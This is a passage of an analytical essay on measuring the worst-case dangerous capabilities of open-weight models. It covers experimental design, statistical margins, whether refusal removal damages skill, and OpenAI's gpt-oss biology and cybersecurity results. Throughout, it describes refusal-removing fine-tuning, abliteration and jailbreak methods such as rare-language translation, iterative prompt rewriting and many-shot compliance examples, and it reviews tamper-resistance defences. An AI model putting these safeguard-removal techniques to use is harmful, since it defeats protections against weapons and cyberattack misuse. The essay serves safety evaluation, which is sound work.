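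The score of the version trained on both kinds of data is just as hard to calculate from the other versions' scores. Adding the separate effects of the two datasets to the released model's score gives 42.5%, and multiplying the ratios gives 50%. The true score could be lower than either estimate if training on one dataset undid some of what the model learned from the other.

Leaving out the version trained only on domain data is a smaller loss for a worst-case assessment, because the assessor can still measure what domain data add once refusals are gone. Wallace and colleagues describe three versions for their biology tests: the released model, one with compliance training only, and one trained on a mixture of biology data, compliance data and practice with a web browser. They don't describe a biology version without the compliance data, so their comparison can show what the biology data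 and browsing practice together added after refusals were gone, but not the interaction between that training and refusal removal.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's plans for these experiments. It asked for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, with failures divided into refusals and lack of capability. OpenAI responded with graphs that include the version trained only for compliance, which provide the third score needed for attribution, and METR counted the request as met. Labelling each failed answer as a refusal or a lack of capability would also show how many refusals remained in each version.

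Fewer versions can be enough on tests that draw no refusals. According to Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss never refused on their cybersecurity tests, so comparing the released model with the domain-trained one is enough to measure the effect of the domain training there. (This assumes that compliance training leaves skill unchanged, which an assessor should check.)

### Keeping everything else the same

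Subtracting one score from another isolates the effect of the data only if the versions match in every other way. The amount of training is easy to get wrong. If an assessor joins the two datasets to make the version with both, that version trains for longer than the others, and some of its gain may come from the extra training. If the assessor instead cuts both datasets to keep the total constant, the version with both is trained on less domain data than the version with domain data only.

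Neutral text avoids both problems. Wherever a version lacks one kind of data, the assessor adds the same amount of text on an unrelated, permitted subject. One version then combines compliance data with neutral text, another combines them with piano manuals, and each dataset is the same size wherever it appears. The neutral text should also have the same format as the data it replaces. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training on multiple-choice questions can change how a model responds to everything, and if the formats differ, an assessor could mistake that change for an effect of knowledge about pianos.

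Neutral text works like a placebo. The *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* gives an example where the control for one drug is a placebo and the control for the other is a low dose, so "absent" doesn't have to mean that patients receive nothing.

The design now needs a fifth version, trained on neutral text alone, because fine-tuning on any data can weaken refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how much this effect can vary between models. The researchers fine-tuned several models on identical sets of 400 conversations, then scored how harmful their responses to 40 harmful prompts were. They included a run with no harmful conversations and separately reported the models' scores before fine-tuning. Harmless data alone removed the safety of all four models trained with the paper's own method,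 raising one model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional refusal training, stayed at 0.12 after fine-tuning on the same harmless data.

In the piano example, suppose training on neutral text alone raised the answer rate from 25% to 35%. The neutral version would score 14%, and the version with domain data would score 17.5% instead of 12.5%. An assessor who compared the domain-data version with the released model would attribute 7.5 points to the manuals, although 4 of those points would have come from training on any text. The neutral version should therefore replace the released model in the formula for the interaction. The report should still include the released model as the baseline for the total gain from fine-tuning.

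All the versions also need the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and judge. Wallace and colleagues write that compliance training and the browser account for most of their biology model's improvement. If an assessor gave a browser only to the version with domain data, any improvement from looking things up would appear to come from the domain data.

A simple way to test the whole procedure is to score the refusal-removed model twice and treat the results as if they came from two versions. Any difference the procedure finds must be a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model, as well as positive controls, which check that the method finds differences the researchers know are real.

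### How many questions the comparison needs

A test score is an estimate, because a different set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different one. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a score near 40% and 1,000 questions, that is 1.55 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the rule for comparing two models that answered separate samples of questions, which is to add the squares of their standard errors and take the square root. The interaction involves four scores, so it adds four squares:

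- Difference between two versions: 1.96 × √2 × 1.55 ≈ 4.3 points
- Interaction: 1.96 × √4 × 1.55 ≈ 6.1 points

These are 95% margins, meaning that the 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of the estimate. The interaction's margin is about 1.4 times as wide, and narrowing it to 4.3 points would take 2,000 questions per version. With 1,000 questions per version, the assessor could easily miss a real interaction. It would have to be about 8.7 points for the assessor to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the one in the example is 7.5.

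Low scores have smaller standard errors, so the margins change slightly at the example's actual scores. Domain data have an effect of 2.5 points on the released model, with a margin of 2.8, so the assessor can't distinguish it from zero. On the refusal-removed model the effect is 10 points with a margin of 4.3, which is clearly distinguishable from zero. Removing refusals therefore makes the effect of domain data much easier to detect. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* examines this dependence in medicine, where the success of one treatment can change a trial's power to detect the effect of the other.

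Showing that both parts of a combination matter can also take far more data than showing that the combination works. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* found that in one scenario a trial needed eight times as many patients to detect both drugs' separate effects, even though each drug contributed at least about a third of the total. The average split in the piano example is far more uneven.

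Many tests of hazardous knowledge are small. The text-only virology test that Wallace and colleagues used has 101 questions. With separate samples of that size and scores near 40%, the margin of error would be about 14 points for a difference between two scores and 19 points for an interaction.

The assessor can reduce the margins of error by asking every version the same questions. Some questions are hard for all the versions, and that shared difficulty largely cancels when the assessor subtracts one version's result from another's on each question. For the interaction, the assessor calculates both − compliance only − domain only + released for each question, then takes the average and its standard error. A question that only the version with both kinds of data gets right contributes 1, and a question that every version gets right contributes 0. If the correlation between any two versions'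 results is 0.5, the variance halves, so the margin for a difference falls from 4.3 to 3.0 points and the margin for the interaction falls from 6.1 to 4.3.

Refusals limit this benefit. If one version scores 10% because it refuses most questions and another scores 40%, their question-by-question results can't have a correlation above about 0.41, even if the stronger version answers correctly every question the weaker one does. The results of two versions that answer freely can correlate much more strongly. Using the same questions is therefore most useful for measuring what domain data add once refusals are gone.

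Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so asking each question several times and averaging the results narrows the margin further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models answer different questions once each, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. If they answer the same questions, the threshold is 8 points, and if they also answer each question several times, it falls to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the reductions may be different where refusals cause much of the variation.

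Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which treats each group of related questions as one unit. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

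Before the test, the assessor should decide how small an effect would count as negligible. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that domain data added nothing, because the test may have been too small to find it. If effects within 3 points of zero count as negligible, a test with a margin of error of 4.3 points can't show that the effect is negligible, whatever the estimate. A common shortcut for planning the number of questions is to calculate the number needed for separate samples and multiply it by one minus the correlation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the result is wrong by about a factor of two when the models are close.

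Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models if the random seed differs, and Wang points out that a seed affects many questions at once. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each of the four trained versions, this variation alone gives the interaction a margin of error of 7.8 points, even with unlimited questions. That is larger than the 7.5-point interaction. Three runs of each version, twelve in all, would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points.

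## Whether removing refusals changes skill

In the piano example, compliance data raised the answer rate from 25% to 100%, and we assumed that the refusal-corrected score stayed at 40%. If training a model to stop refusing also makes it better or worse at piano tuning, the difference in performance between the released model and the refusal-removed one reflects changes in both willingness and skill. Experiments suggest that the change in skill is usually small but occasionally very large, so an assessor has to measure it for each model.

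### How the training could move a score

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge. The loss it minimises is computed only on the training examples, so it does not penalise a change that makes the answers in those examples more likely but also makes the model worse at, say, arithmetic. Severe degradation of existing skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk if the grader rewards the model for complying without checking whether the answer is right.

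Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing can also lower its scores without removing its knowledge. The model may copy the style of the training examples as well as learn to comply. If the examples are short and offhand, it may start to answer hard questions in one line, without the step-by-step reasoning that used to lead it to the right answer.

The score can also rise without the model learning anything new about the subject. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions about pianos, but for 10 of those 50 it writes out the right option and leaves off the letter. A program that grades only the letter gives it 40%. Fine-tuning on compliance examples that happen to end in a letter could raise the score to 50% without teaching the model anything about pianos.

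With open answers, an automated grader may reward detail whether or not it is true. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a grader that later studies of refusal removal also use. It records whether a response refuses (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't) and rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion:

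score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Neither rating compares the response with a known right answer. The grader's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, also tell it to give the higher rating when in doubt. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders and found that StrongREJECT was one of the two that best matched human labels, so it is a sensible way to check whether a jailbreak worked. But a model whose answers become longer and more confident after fine-tuning could score higher without any gain in knowledge.

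### Jailbreaks that lower the quality of answers

Earlier researchers reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more likely to comply.

A bad answer from a released model could be a half-hearted refusal or a real failure, so the researchers ran two experiments in which refusals should play no part. In the first, they measured how often each of 37 jailbreaks got three ordinary models to answer 313 forbidden requests. They then used the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had already removed its safety training, so that differences in score would reflect the quality of the answers. In the second, they gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a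 multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals tended to produce worse answers.

This doesn't directly apply to worst-case fine-tuning. Many jailbreaks make a question harder to answer by disguising it, for example by encoding it or translating it into a rare language, whereas compliance training doesn't change the question.

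### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure whether answers were correct, not just convincing, so they needed questions with known answers that models would refuse. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse either school mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. The two fine-tuned Llama models refused about 95% of the mathematics problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the mathematics problems to be about bombs and other alarming things, which triggered the model's own refusals.

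The researchers then applied eight kinds of attack and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy before anyone had taught it to refuse:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

The accuracy after the attack covers only the questions the model attempted, so it is a refusal-corrected score.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks and was highest for one in which a second language model keeps rewriting the text around a question until the target model answers. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems, and this attack reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. The worst loss in any of the experiments was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the same problems reworded to be about unicorns and other harmless oddities, so strange wording alone can't explain the loss.

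Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy after an attack was no smaller in larger models and no greater on harder mathematics. They also found no clear link between how often an attack got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy, whereas Souly and colleagues reported one. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests that newer models may lose less accuracy.

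Fine-tuning was among the attacks that largely preserved accuracy. This result is the closest to worst-case fine-tuning, but it is only partly reassuring. The researchers undid the refusals by training the models on legitimate question-and-answer pairs from the refused subject, which also gave the models practice in that subject and could have hidden some damage. An assessor's compliance data may contain no piano questions, in which case the model gets no practice to make up for what it loses.

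Another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, also had a low tax. But under this attack, one of the models answered less than 20% of the biosecurity questions. If the questions it answered were mostly easy ones, the true loss is larger than the measured tax.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model to refuse one subject harmed its skill in others. A model fine-tuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on 1,425 questions in the social sciences and humanities, up from 83.6% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy competition mathematics, down from 88.5%. Kim and Kim found that changing the refusals in a model's safety training made a negligible difference to its scores on general tests. An assessor therefore has little reason to expect that removing refusals will restore general skill lost to refusal training.

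### Models with altered weights

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) directly tests whether removing refusals changes skill in six open models. The researchers edited the weights to remove refusals and, as a control, made a random edit of the same kind. They then gave each version 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Model | Score before editing | Change after refusal removal (points) | Change after random edit (points) |
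|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Scores for five of the six models changed by less than a point, about as much as they did after a random edit. Qwen3-32B lost 2.1 points, which could still be due to chance on 1,000 questions. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss also kept its general skill after OpenAI's anti-refusal training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports mean capability changes from −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points in a comparison of 42 altered models from November 2026. Differences of one or two points in that comparison are within the noise.

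The MMLU check limited each model to four tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for the first letter from A to D. This test can't detect whether a model has become worse at writing a paragraph.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested both multiple-choice and free-form answers. The researchers removed refusals from Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions hardly changed. The researchers counted the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so they got an answer even from a model that was about to refuse. But when the models answered 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words, a judge model typically rated the fine-tuned versions 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models.

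Fine-tuning on harmless data also lowered the ratings, while a method that removes refusals without training left them about the same. The damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from the absence of refusals. The five-version design includes a version trained only on neutral text, which shows how much damage fine-tuning does without compliance data.

### The most compliant model may be the least useful

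An assessor looking for the worst case might try several ways of removing refusals and keep the version that complies most, but that version may also have lost skill. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. From each set of trials, it kept the version with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that version had lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even with that limit, every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 out of 1.

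When the researchers dropped the limit, the search sometimes picked badly damaged models. Under one kind of fine-tuning, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest harmfulness score got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Hossain and colleagues doubt that such a model would help an attacker much in practice, despite its very high StrongREJECT score.

Low skill can also make a model look safer. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion version. The two models refused about equally often (12% and 10%, respectively), but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

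The 10% limit is useful but rough. It allows a model that starts at 59% to lose almost 6 points. A skill test with 560 questions, as used by Hossain and colleagues, has a margin of error of several points, so some of the 40 trials could pass by luck. A version that passes may have lost as much skill as domain data would later add.

A single general test catches most broad damage. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. None of these tests is about biology, so they don't show that a general test would catch damage confined to biology.

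*SDD* (2025) describes a defence designed to make a model's general skill decline sharply after malicious fine-tuning but leave it intact after harmless fine-tuning. An assessor who tried one attack on such a model might conclude that nobody could misuse it. When Hossain and colleagues searched for attacks that preserved skill, however, two models with this defence had average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended versions. A sharp loss of skill after one attack is therefore weak evidence that every attack would have the same effect.

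### What damage does to an assessment

Suppose compliance training lowers the piano model's accuracy from 40% to 30%, and training on the piano manuals would add 5 points to an undamaged model. Suppose the manuals also repair the damage by giving the model practice at answering carefully. The model trained on both kinds of data then scores 45%, the same as if compliance training had done no damage.

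| | No damage | Damage that the manuals repair |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance data only | 40% | 30% |
| Domain data only | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |
| Gain from domain data once refusals are gone | 5 points | 15 points |
| Interaction | 3.75 points | 13.75 points |

The refusal-removed model now understates the hazard, because someone who removed the refusals without damaging the model would get 40%, not 30%. The manuals also appear to add 15 points, although the model learned only 5 points' worth from them. The ratio measure of interaction rises from 1 to 1.33, so the two kinds of data seem to reinforce each other, when the manuals are only repairing damage done by the refusal-removal data. A developer who believed these figures might concentrate on keeping manuals away from misusers, although the released model already had most of the skill that the manuals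 appear to add.

If training on the manuals doesn't repair the damage, the model trained on both kinds of data scores 35%. The 5-point gain from the manuals is then correct, but the worst-case score is 10 points too low.

### Checks for damage and false gains

The assessor can give the released model and the refusal-removed model the same tests in unrelated subjects that neither model refuses. At least one test should ask for worked solutions or paragraphs, because multiple-choice answers can fail to reveal the kind of loss that Dombrowski and colleagues found. The tests also need to be large, because even with 1,000 shared questions the margin of error can be 3 points, which is too wide to detect a smaller loss.

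Harmless questions from the same field are a closer check. For the piano model, these could be about the piano's history or the wood in its soundboard, as long as the released model answers them freely. Any change in the score should then reflect a change in skill. If scores fall on these questions but not in unrelated subjects, the damage is probably confined to the field. If scores stay steady in both, a poor score on the questions the released model refused is more likely to mean that the model never learned the answers or is still withholding them.

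Even this check is indirect, because Dombrowski and colleagues estimate dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy on harmless questions by the rate of compliance with dangerous requests. They acknowledge that this estimate is too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones.

When a score falls, the assessor should check whether the model got the answers wrong or only formatted them incorrectly. Hossain and colleagues did this for a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended versions scored at least 40%. In 22% of its responses it gave no answer letter, often writing out an option instead. When a language model graded the answers by content, the score rose to 24%, so formatting accounted for only 6 points of the gap and most of the loss was real. Another defended model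 kept repeating an answer from the worked examples in the prompt, but it still scored only 8% when Hossain and colleagues removed the examples.

A score that rises after refusal removal needs the same scrutiny. If the gain appears when a grader rates how convincing the answers are, but not on questions with fixed answers, the model may just be writing more. An expert can check the answers for errors to determine whether its skill improved.

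If the checks show damage, the assessor can train another refusal-removed version and test it again, or report the existing score as a lower bound on what the model could do without refusals. The assessor can also train the damaged model on neutral text to show how much of a later gain is repair. In the example, if the damaged model improves from 30% to 40% after training on an unrelated subject in the same format as the manuals, then 10 of the 15 points credited to the manuals didn't require text about pianos.

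## What domain data added in published assessments

The fullest source on what domain data added is OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues published on 5 August 2025. They fine-tuned the model once for biology and once for cybersecurity. In biology, the scores rose substantially, mostly because of refusal removal and a web browser. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused, domain training barely changed the scores.

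### The assumed misuser and the comparisons

The researchers worked on gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion weights and is the larger of the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released. They assumed a misuser with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect material from a hazardous field, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This misuser couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods, which an outsider wouldn't have. A small gain from domain data would therefore be much harder to attribute to a lack of effort than in the study by Gopal and colleagues, who spent about $20 on their virology training.

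OpenAI judges such results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High level in both fields. For biology they used a refusal-removed version of o3, to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. They also tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) without fine-tuning them.

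Comparing gpt-oss with these outside models helps show whether releasing it would add to existing danger. Measuring what domain data added requires comparing versions of gpt-oss with each other. The three biology versions were the released model, a refusal-removed model, and a model with further training in biology. The biology training combined public question sets, private material built with specialists, synthetic exercises aimed at the model's weakest skill, practice with a web browser, and compliance data. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

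### The biology results

The researchers used four main biology tests. The expert scores in the table come from their paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Format | Refusals by the released model | Expert score | Biology-trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers | Every question | About 20% | Above the experts |
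| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple choice | Not substantial | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Short answers | None | 42% (median), 54% (upper baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers | Not substantial | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response only because it refused to answer. After compliance training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests. OpenAI also reports that all the refusal-removed variants of gpt-oss seemed able to put together relevant information on every stage the test covers. This suggests the released model already had much of the knowledge.

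Training on the full biology mixture raised the model's score from zero to above the expert baseline of about 20%. The charts include the refusal-removed model's scores, but the text doesn't give the number of points that refusal removal added alone or how many more the biology mixture added.

The other three tests measure skill better because refusals had little or no effect on the released model's scores. On TroubleshootingBench, the released gpt-oss already did significantly better than the other open models, as did the biology-trained version, so the domain data can't explain the lead. On ProtocolQA, the biology-trained version still scored below the experts, even though the researchers had added exercises specifically for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

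On Tacit Knowledge, every model in the model card's comparison scored between 63% and 80%, so fine-tuning can't have separated any two of them by more than 17 points. Wallace and colleagues put the biology-trained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, whereas the model card has o3 first. The numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the release version, but a one-point difference would be too small to matter in any case.

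SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the biology-trained model scored roughly the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In its wider assessment, which included agent tasks and manual probing, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth.

Some comparisons probably overstate how well gpt-oss performs relative to other open models. The three other models also refused questions on Gryphon Free Response, so the researchers used jailbreak prompts and sampled repeatedly until a model answered. Souly and Nikolić and their colleagues found that jailbreaks can make answers worse. gpt-oss needed no jailbreak because training had already removed its refusals. Even so, the differences between its score and those of the other three models were within the noise.

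### Why the interaction is unknown

Wallace and colleagues describe no biology version trained on domain data alone, so nobody can calculate the interaction between refusal-removal data and domain data from the published results, even with every score in the charts.

A test on which the released model refuses everything makes the missing version especially important. Suppose a piano model starts at 0%, compliance data raise it to 40%, and both kinds of data together raise it to 50%. Write D for the score after training on piano manuals alone. Then:

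interaction = 50 − 40 − D + 0 = 10 − D

If the manuals leave every refusal in place, D is 0% and the interaction is 10 points. If they weaken the refusals enough for the model to score 10%, the interaction is zero, and if it scores 20%, the interaction is −10 points. The three known scores are consistent with each of these results.

A ratio measure doesn't help because it multiplies the score of the version trained on both kinds of data by the released model's score, which is zero. The result is zero if D is above zero and undefined if D is also zero.

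The published comparison can still show what the biology mixture added once refusals were gone, but that mixture included more than biology.

### Browser or biology data

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a browser because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. They attribute most of the biology model's improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser, which would leave less than half of the gain for the biology data. They give no breakdown that would let readers check this judgement.

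The refusal-removed model and the biology-trained model differ in at least three ways: the biology data, the practice at browsing, and the amount of training. Gains that came from browsing practice could easily be credited to the biology data.

| Training after refusal removal | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Piano manuals only | 43% |
| Browsing practice only | 47% |
| Both | 50% |

An assessor who trained only the last version would see a 10-point gain and might attribute all of it to the manuals, which added 3 points. An assessor who trained all four versions and tested each with the same browser could separate the manuals' effect from the rest of the gain.

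According to OpenAI, the gpt-oss variants had browsing enabled on the long-answer test both with and without the adversarial fine-tuning. Where that holds, a difference in browser access can't explain the gap between them, although more practice at searching still could. The rival open models had no browser on that test. To estimate how much browsing might help them, the researchers looked at Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that seems to use DeepSeek's R1.

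It matters a lot to a developer whether the model's answers came from domain training or web search. If domain training put new knowledge into the weights, someone who wants to misuse the model needs the training material and the skill to use it. If the model looked the answers up, the knowledge was already on the web, and any open model that can search well may be able to find it. Filtering the pretraining data wouldn't remove it from the web.

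A model with a browser can also score higher by finding the test's answers online, which an assessor could mistake for a gain in skill. For ProtocolQA and a virology test, OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to catch cheating, and had people review every record the classifier flagged.

OpenAI had cut several biology-related sources by about half in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The researchers trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same compliance data, and expected it to be better at biology than gpt-oss, but it wasn't. They concluded that the reduction had made little difference, and that a misuser might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology texts.

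That conclusion is plausible but rests on two models that may differ in other ways. Halving some sources also leaves plenty of biology in the data. Casper and colleagues report better results from filtering out whole scientific domains, and a model trained that way might learn much more from domain data.

### The cybersecurity results

The researchers trained the cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberately flawed program or breaks a cipher to find hidden text. It could use a terminal and a browser. They trained it mainly on high-school and college-level challenges, then tested it on professional ones and on five network exercises, in which an agent has to chain several steps to get through a simulated network.

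On the professional challenges, the domain-trained version of gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but within the original's confidence interval. It scored three points below o3. On the network exercises, o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored zero without hints.

The two OpenAI documents differ on whether models succeeded when given hints, which were rough plans for completing the exercise. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero unless they had hints, which implies some successes with them. The model card reports no successes even with hints. In both accounts, domain training didn't produce a model that could complete an exercise unaided.

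The cybersecurity results isolate the effect of domain data much better than the biology results do. The released model never refused, so any improvement after domain training must be a gain in skill. Wallace and colleagues mention no compliance data in the cybersecurity training, which makes the comparison even cleaner.

The browser is a less likely explanation here too. Even after training with it, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. A model classifier produced both figures. The remaining explanations are the challenges themselves and the general effect of extra training. Training another version for equally long on unrelated material would have separated the two.

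### How small the cybersecurity effect could be

The domain data may have had an effect even where the result was "within the confidence interval". The researchers describe the intervals as 95% intervals, but a footnote gives their ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would make them 90% intervals. The researchers also calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge, not the challenges, so the intervals don't account for variation due to which challenges were in the test. This makes them too narrow for estimating how well gpt-oss would do on professional challenges in general.

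Both versions faced the same challenges, so comparing their results challenge by challenge might have detected a smaller effect than comparing two separate intervals can.

OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. This is a reasonable choice for a worst case, since someone misusing the model can often try again, but it makes gains hard to see on challenges that the model could already solve some of the time. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹². If training raises p from 30% to 40% on a challenge, that chance rises only from 98.6% to 99.8%. On a hard challenge, raising p from 1% to 2% increases it from about 11% to 22%.

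The network exercises provide even less evidence about the domain data. Every version scored zero, so the exercises were too hard to show whether any of them had improved. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each exercise. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 30 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 30 failures on one exercise rule out only success rates above roughly 10%. Partial credit for completing some of the steps would have made progress easier to see.

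The researchers also tried to raise the scores by fine-tuning gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and by having gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of the alternatives added more than four points. The researchers then fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They call this method naive, and 367 is far more attempts than they measured.

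### Why domain training added so little

Wallace and colleagues think the cybersecurity gain was small because there were no refusals to remove and browsing rarely helped. Removing refusals and browsing had helped most in biology. Most failures also had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misread tool output, overlooked hints, or abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent before release, so the researchers weren't surprised that some more practice on security puzzles didn't fix these problems.

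I find this explanation fairly convincing for gpt-oss, but it depends on what the model had already learned.

 A model with less agent training before release might gain more from the same puzzles.

The researchers also list reasons why they may have underestimated what a misuser could achieve:

- Their training material was fairly small and had gaps. It covered cryptography puzzles well, for instance, but included no previously unknown flaws in real software.
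- Their agents used basic tools. Other research has found that more elaborate set-ups, which keep track of progress and delegate parts of a task, can improve performance.
- Many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge more than reasoning. Further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than reinforcement learning did.

All three mean that the measured gains are lower bounds on what domain data could add. The last also qualifies the o4-mini result, because the researchers doubt that more biology texts would bring quick gains but don't rule out slower ones.

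The comparison with rival models has other limits. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some have margins of error several points wide. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated those models' worst case. They expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached the High level in either field. The company cited the results as one reason for releasing the weights. METR (2025) reviewed the fine-tuning method but not the merits of the release.

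### Evidence from 2026

The gain from domain training was small in cybersecurity, but not in every field. A January 2026 study found that domain training raised measured chemistry skill in models whose refusals had already been removed.

Release reports from 2026 provide less evidence about domain data than the gpt-oss paper does. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning variants of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then running them on its tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The company says the variants gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open models, but it gives no scores.

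Thinking Machines describes its study as one of worst-case capabilities but mentions no domain data. The result applies to someone who only removes the refusals. It can't show what a misuser with expert material and a large budget, as assumed in the gpt-oss assessment, could add.

That omission matters more given the company's own hypothesis that much dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, not general reasoning, and that developers might therefore be able to withhold it during pretraining. If that's right, a model that never saw those documents would score low even without refusals, but a malicious user who had them could gain a lot from domain training. A test with compliance data alone would then miss most of the danger in the models whose developers had filtered their data most carefully.

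The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing open weights. It warns that ordinary tests of a model's responses give only a lower bound on the worst case.

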